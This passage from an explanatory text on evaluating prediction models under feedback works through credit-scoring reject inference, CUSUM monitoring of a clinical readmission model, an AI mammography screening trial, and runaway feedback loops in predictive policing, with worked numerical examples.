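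To estimate what better evaluation is worth, the researchers used each method to choose the most profitable approval rate between 10% and 50%. They report that Bayesian evaluation earned $29.27 more per loan. They also report that its largest gain was 5.67 cents per dollar lent, which is only about $21 on a $375 loan, so the exact amount is uncertain. Even the lower figure is about seven times the gain from better training. The advantage disappears if defaults cost the lender very little or almost the whole loan, because every method then leads to the same approval rate.

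### How many rejects would default?

An auditor without random approvals can still calculate worst-case bounds on the bad rate among all applicants. Monedo historically approved 20% to 40% of applicants. Suppose it approved 300 of every 1,000, and 39% of those loans, or 117, were bad. The bad rate among all applicants would be about 12% (117/1,000) if every rejected applicant would have repaid, and about 82% ((117 + 700)/1,000) if every one would have defaulted.

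The random sample narrows this range considerably. If 66% of all applicants are bad risks, that is 660 of the 1,000. Subtracting the 117 who were approved leaves 543 among the 700 rejects, or about 78%. Sampling error in the 66% figure makes the plausible range about 75% to 81%. The result also depends on the approval rate. It would be 73% if the lender approved 20% of applicants and 84% if it approved 40%.

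An auditor should not take the approval rate from the research file, where 69% of the applications the lender scored are approvals. At that approval rate, the overall bad rate could not exceed 58% even if every reject defaulted, and an overall bad rate of 66% would require 125% of rejects to default. The file may leave out many rejections, or the randomly approved applicants may come from a different period or a riskier population. If the populations differ, the 78% figure is also unreliable. To check, an auditor would need the dates of the random approvals and a complete count of applications over the same period.

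Public loan data can leave even more uncertainty. Lending Club's records for 2012, as prepared for *Hidden Tails*, contain 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted, and 337,277 rejected applications. The default rate among all these applicants could be anywhere from 2% to 89%, depending on how many of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. The file also gives the requested amount for rejected applicants but the loan amount, which staff may have reduced, for borrowers. A model's estimates of risk could therefore reflect this difference in record-keeping.

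### The cost and ethics of random approvals

According to Ehrhardt and colleagues, approving everyone in a control group is theoretically perfect but costly. At the loan terms assumed above, a lender would lose about $80 per loan on a group with a 66% bad rate, or roughly $158,000 on 1,967 loans. The lender would have approved some of these applicants anyway, so the experiment accounts for only part of that loss. A sample of that size measures the bad rate to within about two percentage points. A sample of 500 would cost about a quarter as much and measure it to within about four points. Building a new scorecard takes many more loans than checking an old one, which is another reason to use random approvals mainly for evaluation.

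Random approvals also harm some borrowers. If 78% of rejected applicants would default, a lender that approves them at random knows that most will fall into arrears and may face fees, debt collection and a worse credit record. But the other 22% would repay, and without random approvals the lender may never find out that it is refusing them.

A trial in Nigeria shows one way to reduce the risk. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) describes a digital lender that approved half of 46,937 new applicants regardless of their credit score. It offered approved applicants a randomly chosen maximum first loan of between about $2.75 and $35.75. The trial found that access to such loans can improve people's sense of well-being. This is evidence that random approvals do not always harm borrowers, but the loans were very small and the result may not hold for larger ones.

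With small loans, the auditor also learns Y(small loan) instead of Y(usual loan), and someone who repays $3 may be unable to repay $300. Other safeguards can affect repayment too. For example, borrowers may have less reason to repay if the lender promises not to report defaults to credit bureaus. The lender should still limit the harm it risks, and the auditor should report the terms of the loans given to randomly selected borrowers.

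In some countries a lender can avoid part of this cost by checking credit bureau records to see how applicants it rejected repaid other lenders. The records show repayment only for those who obtained credit elsewhere, perhaps on different terms.

### When the score or the loan causes the default

Even complete repayment records don't show a borrower's risk independently of the loan. Suppose a scorecard predicts that 14% of a group of applicants will default, the lender therefore charges them 30% interest, and 14% default. The forecast matches the outcome, but if only 10% would have defaulted at 15% interest, the higher rate caused four of every 14 defaults. An auditor should therefore specify the loan's size, price and repayment schedule when estimating the risk of default.

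*Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) measured the effect of the score itself on default. When a consumer applies for credit, the lender's request for their credit report counts as an inquiry, which can lower their score. American scoring rules count several inquiries within 14 days as one. Duarte and Fonseca used the cutoff method described earlier to compare consumers just inside and just outside this limit. An additional counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. Among people with earlier negative entries on their credit records, the additional inquiry raised default over the next two years by 3.2 percentage points. It had no effect on default among people with clean records. Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling for people with earlier negative entries.

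They also show that companies that produce scores may have little reason to prevent self-fulfilling defaults. A company that wanted accurate forecasts would try to limit them, but not one that only wanted to separate defaulters from non-defaulters. Each default caused by a low score makes the separation look better and raises the AUC, as in the radiotherapy example.

The effect may be larger for some borrowers. Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate* describes research on an online lending marketplace. The research used a March 2020 regulatory change that altered the scores of people with similar risk, and estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the FICO score, a widely used American credit score, cut the default rate by 76% over the following year. The period overlaps with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when repayment was unusual, so the figure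 may not apply to normal times.

A lender can measure the effect of loan terms directly by assigning them at random, but it must make sure that the terms do not also change who borrows. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) describes a trial that assigned borrowers to the existing contract, a contract with structured payments, or a choice between the two. Potential borrowers completed a survey before learning which contract was on offer, and 96.1% of them went on to take a loan. There was no detectable difference between contracts in the number or size of loans. Without this check, an auditor could not tell whether a difference in default rates arose because a contract changed people's ability to repay or because it attracted different borrowers.

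### Applicants who adapt to the score

Lenders increasingly use information that applicants can change. In *The Rise of Fintechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues studied more than 250,000 observations and found that simple traces people leave when visiting a website predicted default at least as well as credit bureau scores. Monedo's features included the device an applicant used, the number of clicks and the time taken to complete the form. Applicants could change some of these as easily as they could change their credit card use.

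Suppose 1,000 applicants have a feature the scorecard favors, and 10% of them would default. Another 200 applicants, 30% of whom would default, learn to display it too. If their ability to repay hasn't changed, the group's default rate rises to (100 + 60)/1,200, or 13.3%. If getting the feature also reduced their risk to 10%, the group's rate stays at 10%. An auditor can look for such a rise among approved applicants, but should compare it with changes in other groups to rule out ordinary drift.

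Attempts to improve a score can also reveal information about an applicant's risk. Burke, Mihaly and Jamison (2019), in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, studied a "credit-builder loan", a product sold to people who want a better credit score. They randomly encouraged some people to take one and found no average effect on scores. People who already had loans did worse, while those without loans did better. But people who chose the product tended to be better risks than those who did not, so taking it gave lenders useful information.

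This information could lose its value if lenders began to reward the product and riskier applicants took it for that reason. A random sample taken before the change would not show this, so the lender would need to approve some applicants at random again afterwards.

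## Clinical prediction: monitoring a model whose warnings change treatment

A clinical model that was accurate at launch can become unsafe later, for example because the hospital starts to admit sicker patients. If the hospital tracks recorded accuracy to detect this, the effects of its own treatment may mislead it. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, an effective treatment halved the recorded PPV although the model had not changed. When the PPV falls, the hospital needs to know whether the model is getting worse or the treatment is working.

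Feng and colleagues work through this problem for a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge. The doctor sees the prediction and either schedules a follow-up appointment or discharges the patient without one. The model estimates each patient's risk of readmission under both options.

### What should set off an alarm

Suppose the hospital approved the model because of its PPV and its negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged patients who do not return. Feng and colleagues compare three criteria the hospital could monitor after approval.

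The easiest criterion to interpret is that the average PPV and NPV stay above set thresholds, both with follow-up and without it. But an average can hide a decline in one group of patients. If the PPV falls from 50% to 40% among older patients and rises from 50% to 60% among an equal number of younger ones, the average is still 50%.

A stricter criterion requires the PPV and NPV to stay above their thresholds within each of several subgroups chosen in advance. The hospital then needs enough early data on each subgroup to set thresholds for it. The hospital also runs more tests, so it must require stronger evidence from each one to avoid extra false alarms.

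The strictest criterion is that the model is not overconfident about any kind of patient. For a patient with features x who receives care a, this means

s × [f(x, a) − P(Y(a) = 1 | x)] ≤ δ.

Here f is the predicted risk, P is the true risk, and δ is a small tolerance. The sign s is +1 for predictions above 50% and −1 for those below. If a patient's true risk is 30%, a prediction of 20% violates the criterion but one of 40% does not. Most readmission risks are well below 50%, so this criterion mainly catches underestimates. A hospital that is also worried about unnecessary appointments would have to check for overestimates separately.

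The hospital can use data from observed care, in which doctors decide as usual, or from randomised care, in which the hospital assigns follow-up with known probabilities. These probabilities may favour whatever the model recommends. The two kinds of data require different assumptions.

| Criterion | Randomised care | Observed care |
|---|---|---|
| Average PPV and NPV | Overlap | Overlap, no hidden confounding, and a preliminary period to estimate propensities |
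| PPV and NPV in subgroups | The same, plus a threshold for each subgroup | The same, plus a threshold for each subgroup |
| No overconfident predictions | No further assumption | No hidden confounding |

The hospital must first learn how doctors respond to the model's predictions, so during the preliminary period it uses the model without monitoring it. The overconfidence criterion requires neither this period nor any weighting, because the hospital compares each patient's outcome with the prediction for the care that patient received.

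### Updating the chart

Feng and colleagues monitor each criterion with a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, a method factories have long used to detect production faults. The chart adds up evidence against the model, one patient at a time, and raises an alarm when the total crosses a control limit. If the total falls below zero, it is reset to zero before the next patient, so a long good record cannot offset a recent decline.

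For the overconfidence criterion with a tolerance of 2 percentage points, each patient adds

s × (predicted risk − outcome) − 0.02,

where the outcome is 1 for a readmission and 0 otherwise. Suppose the chart stands at 30.00 and the control limit is 30.90.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Readmitted? | Added to chart | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | No | −0.22 | 29.78 |
| 2 | 70% | Yes | −0.32 | 29.46 |
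| 3 | 20% | Yes | +0.78 | 30.24 |
| 4 | 70% | No | +0.68 | 30.92 |

The fourth patient sets off the alarm. One patient's return doesn't prove that the risk has changed, since one in five people with a 20% risk will return. If the true risk of such patients is 20%, each lowers the chart by 0.02 on average, so it tends to stay low. If their true risk rises to 30%, each raises the chart by 0.08 on average, and a chart that starts from zero takes about 390 patients to reach the limit. If the risk rises to 40%, it takes about 170.

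To set the limit, the hospital simulates many sequences of outcomes in which the model's errors are as large as the tolerance allows. It then chooses a limit that only a small share of the simulated charts ever cross. This limit may vary over time. An alarm shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. The model may even have been poorly calibrated from the start, so staff have to investigate before they change anything.

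### How the charts performed in simulations

Feng and colleagues tested the charts on simulated patients whose risks changed suddenly after the first 500 patients. True risks below 50% rose by 10 or 20 percentage points, and true risks above 50% fell by the same amount. The change affected either outcomes with follow-up or outcomes without it. It applied to all patients, to a subgroup that the charts tracked, or to one that only partly matched a tracked subgroup. Every control limit was set to give a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

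They also included a chart that tracked the recorded PPV and NPV without adjusting for treatment. Its performance was erratic. It was the fastest chart when the change affected all patients, but only because the recorded PPV had already dropped when doctors began to act on the model. In some other settings it was among the slowest.

The chart for overconfidence was consistently the most powerful of those that adjusted for treatment, especially when the change was small or affected few patients. But moving risks towards 50% makes a model overconfident by design, so this result may not hold for other kinds of change. None of the three criteria would detect a move away from 50%, even though the predictions would be just as wrong. The comparison favoured the PPV and NPV charts in another respect, because Feng and colleagues gave them more sensitive limits than usual.

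Randomising care sped up detection when the change affected outcomes with follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected outcomes without follow-up. Under observed care, doctors more often chose no follow-up, so the hospital had more data on that option. Feng and colleagues conclude that monitoring overconfidence under observed care is a reasonable strategy for this model, although the hospital may need to recalibrate it first. Their conclusion depends on the hospital having recorded whatever influenced doctors' decisions, and the hospital cannot verify from the data that it has.

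### Why a trusted model is harder to monitor

Monitoring the PPV requires patients who did not get the care that the model recommended, and there are few of them when doctors trust the model. Suppose the required PPV without follow-up is 40%, and the hospital decides by coin toss which flagged patients get an appointment. A flagged patient who gets no follow-up and is readmitted counts twice, so the chart changes by 0.4 − 2 = −1.6. Every other flagged patient adds 0.4. If doctors instead leave only one flagged patient in 20 without follow-up, a readmission among those patients counts 20 times and changes the chart by 0.4 − 20 = −19.6. It takes 49 other flagged patients to cancel that out, so the chart swings widely for reasons unrelated to the model's accuracy.

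The simulations of Feng and colleagues show how quickly overlap can shrink. If the model predicts that follow-up would cut a patient's risk from 80% to 30%, that patient has about a 5% chance of going without follow-up under their formula for doctors who follow the model closely, and a 27% chance under their randomised scheme. Each such patient left without follow-up would count about 21 times in the first case and four times in the second. A more accurate model shrinks overlap further, since doctors have more reason to follow it.

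Doctors' trust in a model can also change over time. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) cites research on TREWS, a sepsis warning system, which found that doctors' likelihood of engaging with its alerts depended on their earlier experience with them. Propensities estimated in the first month may therefore be wrong by the sixth.

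Their 2022 paper avoids propensities by monitoring only untreated patients and comparing outcomes among people with similar predictions. This works if, for a given prediction, the doctor's choice is unrelated to the outcome without treatment, or if it is related but the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain score would return without follow-up, but doctors treat the frailest, so only 30% of untreated patients return. If the true rate rises to 50% and the untreated rate rises to 40%, the hospital sees the full 10-point increase even though both of its readings are too low. But if doctors begin to distrust the model at the same time and pick out frail patients more carefully, the untreated rate may hardly move. In the worst case that Feng and colleagues simulated, simultaneous changes like these reduced the chance of detection by 30%.

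Monitoring untreated patients is also slow to detect changes among patients whom doctors nearly always treat. In one paper's simulation, doctors treated almost everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. This substantially delayed the alarm when the change was largest among high-risk patients, but made little difference when low-risk patients changed as much as high-risk ones. To detect changes that are largest among high-risk patients, the paper suggests randomly withholding the model's recommendation from some patients, where that is ethical.

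### Retraining on treated patients

A hospital may respond to an alarm by retraining the model on recent records. If those records mix treated and untreated patients, retraining can remove a warning because the treatment it prompted worked. In the earlier case, staff treat anyone with a predicted risk above 30%, and treatment halves a 50% risk. A model retrained on the treated patients predicts a 25% risk for similar patients, so staff stop treating them and half deteriorate. Retraining on their records restores the warning. Each version fits the records it was trained on, but every second group of patients misses a treatment that would have halved their risk.

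To avoid this cycle, the hospital has to train the model on outcomes under a stated form of care. In their simulations, Feng and colleagues retrained models only on untreated patients. This approach has the same weakness as monitoring only those patients, because a successful model leaves few untreated high-risk patients to learn from.

Retraining also affects the alarm. After a large simulated change, it delayed the median alarm by 80 patients, and after a smaller one, the chart raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs. Retraining often repaired the model before there was enough evidence to trigger an alarm, so a missing alarm was not necessarily a failure. But the hospital must not use the same outcomes for retraining and monitoring. If an outcome used in the chart also influences the next version of the model, later predictions depend on the evidence against earlier ones, and the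 control limit may be wrong.

Feng and colleagues tried both approaches on past records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. With the model held fixed, the chart began to rise in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery and how healthy they were, and the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, so the alarm alone could not show the cause.

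They then retrained the model after every ten patients, using 40% of the records for retraining and the rest for monitoring. The chart raised no alarm, but this is weak evidence that retraining solved the problem, because splitting the data delayed the start of monitoring until October 2020, months after the version without retraining had begun to fail. The retrained model's AUC was only 0.63. The chart checked whether predicted risks matched outcomes, and a model can pass that check while barely separating patients who will be ill from those who won't.

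### Measuring an outcome the model does not control

All these charts depend on a readmission meaning the same thing whatever the model predicted. Feng and colleagues warn that a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient if the model previously rated that patient as high-risk. In that case, the prediction directly affects the recorded outcome, and adjusting for follow-up appointments does not remove the effect, so the auditor needs an outcome that the model does not influence.

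Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI software scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report that using AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it.

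That comparison provides little information about the cancers radiologists missed, because women with apparently normal mammograms do not get biopsies. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. These cancers are usually found outside the screening programme, so their number does not depend on what the software flagged at screening. The women did not know which group they were in, so this knowledge could not affect how soon they reported a lump.

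*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. The trial met its goal of showing that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher. This is good evidence that a hospital can save radiologists' time without missing many more cancers, but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

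Sensitivity did differ significantly:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Some interval cancers grow after the mammogram, so not all of them were missed. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the images of 46 interval cancers. They classed 17% as clear misses and found no sign of cancer in 41%. Interval cancers are therefore more useful for comparing two ways of screening similar women than for counting errors.

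These figures also don't measure overdiagnosis, which is the detection of a cancer that would never have been diagnosed in the woman's lifetime without screening. Published estimates of its frequency range from about 10% to more than 50%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Detecting such a cancer counts as a success in the sensitivity figure. If radiologists overlook it, it doesn't count as a failure, because it never becomes an interval cancer.

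Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 65 more in the AI group. The standard error of that difference is about 28, so chance may explain part of it. A later screening may also find cancers in the other group that correspond to some of the extra ones. The rest would be overdiagnosis. If all 65 were overdiagnosed, leaving them out would reduce sensitivity with AI from 80.5% to 76.9%.

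Radiologists found 68 in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, with AI and 45 without it, an increase of about half. Only seven more appeared between screenings with AI and four without it, so sensitivity was almost the same, at 91% and 92%. These sensitivity figures can't distinguish between two explanations. Standard screening may have missed many in-situ cancers that caused no symptoms within two years, or AI may have found many that would never have caused symptoms.

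Hernström and colleagues looked for further evidence in the types of cancer found. Low-grade in-situ cancers, the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. There were 12 more high-grade in-situ cancers, which often become invasive, and nine more of intermediate grade, which the researchers accept might add to overdiagnosis. Among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, argues that the additional cancers suggest a real clinical benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but a small tumour may be either one caught early or one that would never have caused harm.

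Later rounds of screening could help settle the question. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* explains that overdiagnosis distorts measures that divide by the number of cancers found, but has almost no effect on the number of advanced cancers among all the women randomised. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer of those women should later have advanced cancer.

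### Asking experts about lost outcomes

After doctors withdraw life support, waiting longer cannot show whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* examines 2,497 patients treated at an American hospital after cardiac arrest. The outcome of interest was whether they would regain consciousness and leave hospital alive if treatment continued. This could not be observed for 1,429 of them, 867 because doctors withdrew life support and the rest because of organ failure or another cardiac arrest.

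Three to five experts reviewed a summary of each of these 1,429 cases and chose one of seven answers, from "no chance" of recovery to "more likely than not". The researchers converted the answers to probabilities and averaged them. They then scored each model separately on the patients with known outcomes and on those with only expert judgements.

| Training method | AUC, known outcomes | Average squared error, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, lost outcomes |
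|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on expert judgements | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy weight on expert judgements | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The three models had similar AUCs, but AUC depends only on the order of the predictions and does not measure whether the probabilities themselves are accurate. The first model gave patients with lost outcomes far higher chances of recovery than the experts did. It had learned from a group in which 68% recovered, whereas most of the experts' estimates for the patients with lost outcomes were 1% or less. The third model agreed closely with the experts, but its error on known outcomes was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by predicting 50% for everyone.

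A model can also agree closely with experts on average and still make errors that matter for treatment. Small differences around a 1% chance of recovery can affect whether doctors and families continue life support. The third model gave uniformly low predictions, even for patients whose chance of recovery every expert had put above 1%.

The experts may be wrong too. They trained in a profession that routinely withdraws treatment from patients like these, so they have seldom seen what happens when it continues, and they may share the pessimism that led to the withdrawals. An auditor could test them by asking for the same judgement on patients whose outcomes are known but hidden from them. If 5% of the patients they gave at most a 1% chance of recovery had recovered, the auditor should not use their judgements as a reference. A good score would be reassuring but not conclusive, because patients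 whose doctors continued treatment probably had better prospects in ways that a case summary does not show.

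## Predictive policing: separating crime from the record of patrols

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime is likely, to help police departments decide where to send patrols. To check the forecasts, an auditor needs to know where crime happened, but police databases contain only the incidents that somebody noticed and recorded. Residents tell the police about some of these incidents, and officers come across others on patrol. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) call the two kinds reported and discovered incidents, and point out that officers can discover incidents only where the department sends them.

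Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences a month. Residents report five in each, and every patrol shift discovers one more. If the department sends 40 shifts to one neighbourhood and ten to the other, it will record 45 offences in the first and 15 in the second. A model that forecasts three times as much crime in the first neighbourhood will match the records perfectly, even though both neighbourhoods have the same number of offences.

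The size of this error depends on the offence. Burglary victims have a reason to call the police, but carrying a knife may go unreported. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife-crime prediction model at West Midlands Police in England among deployed systems. It warns that arrests are an especially poor guide to offending for crimes that officers discover through stop and search.

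Much of the research concerns PredPol, an American system renamed Geolitica in 2021. Its published algorithm comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely. For each area it calculates

predicted rate at time t = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the area's usual rate and the tᵢ are the times of past recorded incidents. Each incident raises the forecast by an amount that fades at speed ω and adds up to θ further expected incidents. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an objection to the analogy: seismographs detect an earthquake wherever it happens, while police detect many crimes only where they patrol.

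### One officer and two areas

Ensign and colleagues study the feedback with a simple model in which one officer patrols areas A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each incident on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the model goes through these steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and put it back. Red sends the officer to A, and black to B.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that area's crime rate.
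3. If the officer finds one, add a ball of that area's colour.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, patrols should split evenly in the long run, but they usually do not. The long-run share for A follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With 60 red and 40 black balls, the share averages 60% and lies between about 50% and 70% in 95% of cases. The starting records therefore have a permanent effect on the split.

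If the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, all patrols eventually go to B. When patrols are split evenly, they add 11 balls for B for every 10 for A, so B gets more visits, which add still more balls for B.

The proof does not establish how long this takes, and when the areas are this similar, it takes extremely long. Ignoring chance, each doubling of the red balls multiplies the black ones by 2^1.1, or about 2.14. Starting from equal numbers, B would reach 90% of patrols only after the red balls had increased 3.5-billion-fold. With rates of 10% and 20%, a ninefold increase would be enough. An auditor of two similar areas is therefore more likely to find the lasting effect of old records than a complete runaway.

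Discarding old records speeds up the process because each new incident makes up a larger share of the remaining data. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each record a 1% chance of being deleted after every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the simulation moved towards sending every patrol to the busier area, although it had only 57% of the incidents.

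### Mixing reported and discovered incidents

PredPol has said that it does not use arrests or drug offences, according to *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021). But leaving out arrests does not remove every incident that officers discover. The news organisation The Markup found, in an investigation quoted by Law360 Canada, that the automatic feed of crime reports to PredPol included incidents reported by officers as well as by the public.

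Ensign and colleagues extend the urn to such mixed data. Residents of both areas now report incidents every day, wherever the officer goes. Let w_d be the weight on discovered incidents and w_r the weight on reported ones, with the two adding up to 1. Let d_A and d_B be the rates at which a visiting officer discovers incidents, and r_A and r_B the rates at which residents report them. If B has the higher discovery rate, A's long-run share of patrols is

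x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ],

where s = r_A/(r_A + r_B) is A's share of reported crime and κ = w_r(r_A + r_B)/[w_d(d_B − d_A)]. The larger κ is, the more the reports hold back the feedback.

Take a crime rate of 10% in A and 20% in B, and assume that both residents and officers record crime at those rates. A's fair share is then 10/30, or 33%. With 90% of the weight on discovered incidents, κ = (0.1 × 0.3)/(0.9 × 0.1) = 1/3, and

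x = 0.667 − √(0.444 − 0.111) = 0.089.

| Weight on discovered incidents | κ | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 9% |
| 50% | 3 | 27% |
| 10% | 27 | 32.5% |
| 0% | – | 33% |

A's share of patrols settles where it equals A's share of the new records. Over 1,000 days with 89 visits to A, the weighted records grow by about 18 in A (eight discovered and ten reported) and 184 in B. A's share of the new records is 18/202, or 9%, which matches its share of patrols. The allocation would therefore look correct to the department, which would have no reason in the new data to change it, even though A gets about a quarter of its fair share.

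### Correcting the input

Ensign and colleagues remove the feedback by filtering the model's input data, without changing the model itself. They keep each discovered incident with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. Suppose A gets 900 of 1,000 visits, B gets 100, and both have a crime rate of 10%. Officers discover 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. Keeping 10% of A's incidents and 90% of B's leaves nine in each area, consistent with their equal crime rates.

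This correction is closely related to the inverse probability weighting described earlier. That weighting would divide 90 by 0.9 and 10 by 0.1, which gives 100 for each area without discarding any records. For mixed data, the correction filters only the discovered incidents and gives full weight to reports from the area the officer did not visit. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated runs of one year each. With the correction, the forecasts fluctuated around the right share, although they remained noisy.

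The correction assumes that an officer's chance of finding an incident reflects the area's crime rate. If areas A and B have equal crime but officers in B search twice as many people, they may find twice as many incidents per visit. The corrected model would then send two-thirds of patrols to B. Ensign and colleagues also assume that residents report crime at its true rate, and they acknowledge that the correction might fail without these assumptions. Their model also doesn't account for patrols deterring crime.

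The correction also requires overlap, so it cannot help a department that always patrols the 20 highest-ranked places and discovers nothing in the rest.

Even a perfect correction would serve the particular goal of making patrols proportional to crime, so that an area with a third of the crime gets a third of the police. Ensign and colleagues justify this goal by imagining a city with exactly enough officers to stop all crime. Real departments have fewer, and a patrol may prevent more harm in one place than another. Counting incidents also gives a stolen bicycle the same weight as a stabbing. The city has to decide whether proportionality is the right goal, though an auditor can test whether patrols meet it.

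### Simulations of Oakland and Baltimore

The best-known study of feedback in policing used Oakland's drug crime records. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated drug use independently of police records by applying a national health survey to a synthetic population with Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many arrests as places outside them.

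They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups. To study feedback, they added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm would have sent patrols, and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted places widened over time.

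This shows what the algorithm does if patrols discover more crime, but Lum and Isaac chose the 20% and did not measure it. The Markup (2021) notes that the study used no actual PredPol predictions. Critics also objected that people do not always use drugs at home and that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replies that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. Lum adds that the feedback result does not depend on where drug use takes place. That is correct, but the result does depend on patrols adding incidents to the data, and how many they add will differ between burglary and drug possession.

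A newer simulation suggests that older methods have the same problem. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot maps over 300 simulated days in Baltimore. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any crime there, so three officers would detect 87.5% of crimes. In half of the eight settings, residents also reported 40% of crimes.

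Feedback concentrated patrols under both approaches. Averaged over the period, PredPol's algorithm led patrols to detect the most crime in seven settings and produced the smallest gap in police share between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. But its bias grew faster, so a longer simulation might have reversed the ranking. In some settings patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland, so an auditor should not infer the direction of bias from another city's results.

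Semsar and colleagues treated Baltimore's recorded crimes as the true crimes, so any bias in the records carried over into the simulation. They also assumed that every neighbourhood had the same reporting rate and that patrols prevented no crime. The study is useful for comparing how algorithms respond to feedback, but it cannot establish how far Baltimore's patrols have diverged from where crime occurs.

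### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received a daily map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. The map came at random from either an algorithm of the kind PredPol uses or a police analyst, and officers did not know which. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on algorithm days and analyst days, adjusting the North Hollywood counts because that division had fewer algorithm days.

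| Division | Arrests in boxes: analyst | Arrests in boxes: algorithm | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes: analyst | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Arrests in the boxes roughly doubled under the algorithm, while total arrests in each division did not change significantly. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the higher crime rate in the algorithm's boxes, since arrests per recorded crime were similar or lower. This is only partly reassuring, because patrols can increase recorded crime as well as arrests.

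The trial found no significant difference between the algorithm and the analysts in the ethnic mix of people arrested, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. But the numbers in the boxes were small. In the three divisions combined, arrests of Black people rose from 82 to 182, of Latino people from 67 to 112, and of white people from 20 to 32. Chance could account for the different rates of increase, but the trial could not rule out a meaningful difference either. It also compared the algorithm only with analysts, so if the analysts' maps already led to biased arrests, the trial would not detect an equal bias under the algorithm.

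The design was poorly suited to detecting feedback. The two kinds of map alternated daily in the same divisions, so incidents discovered on an algorithm day could enter the records the analyst used the next morning, and any slow distortion would affect both groups. The algorithm also used reports of property crime instead of arrests, which should weaken the feedback loop. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to systems of this kind and are more pessimistic about models built on arrests or on offences that police choose whether to pursue. Akpinar and colleagues note that researchers with links to PredPol conducted the study, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

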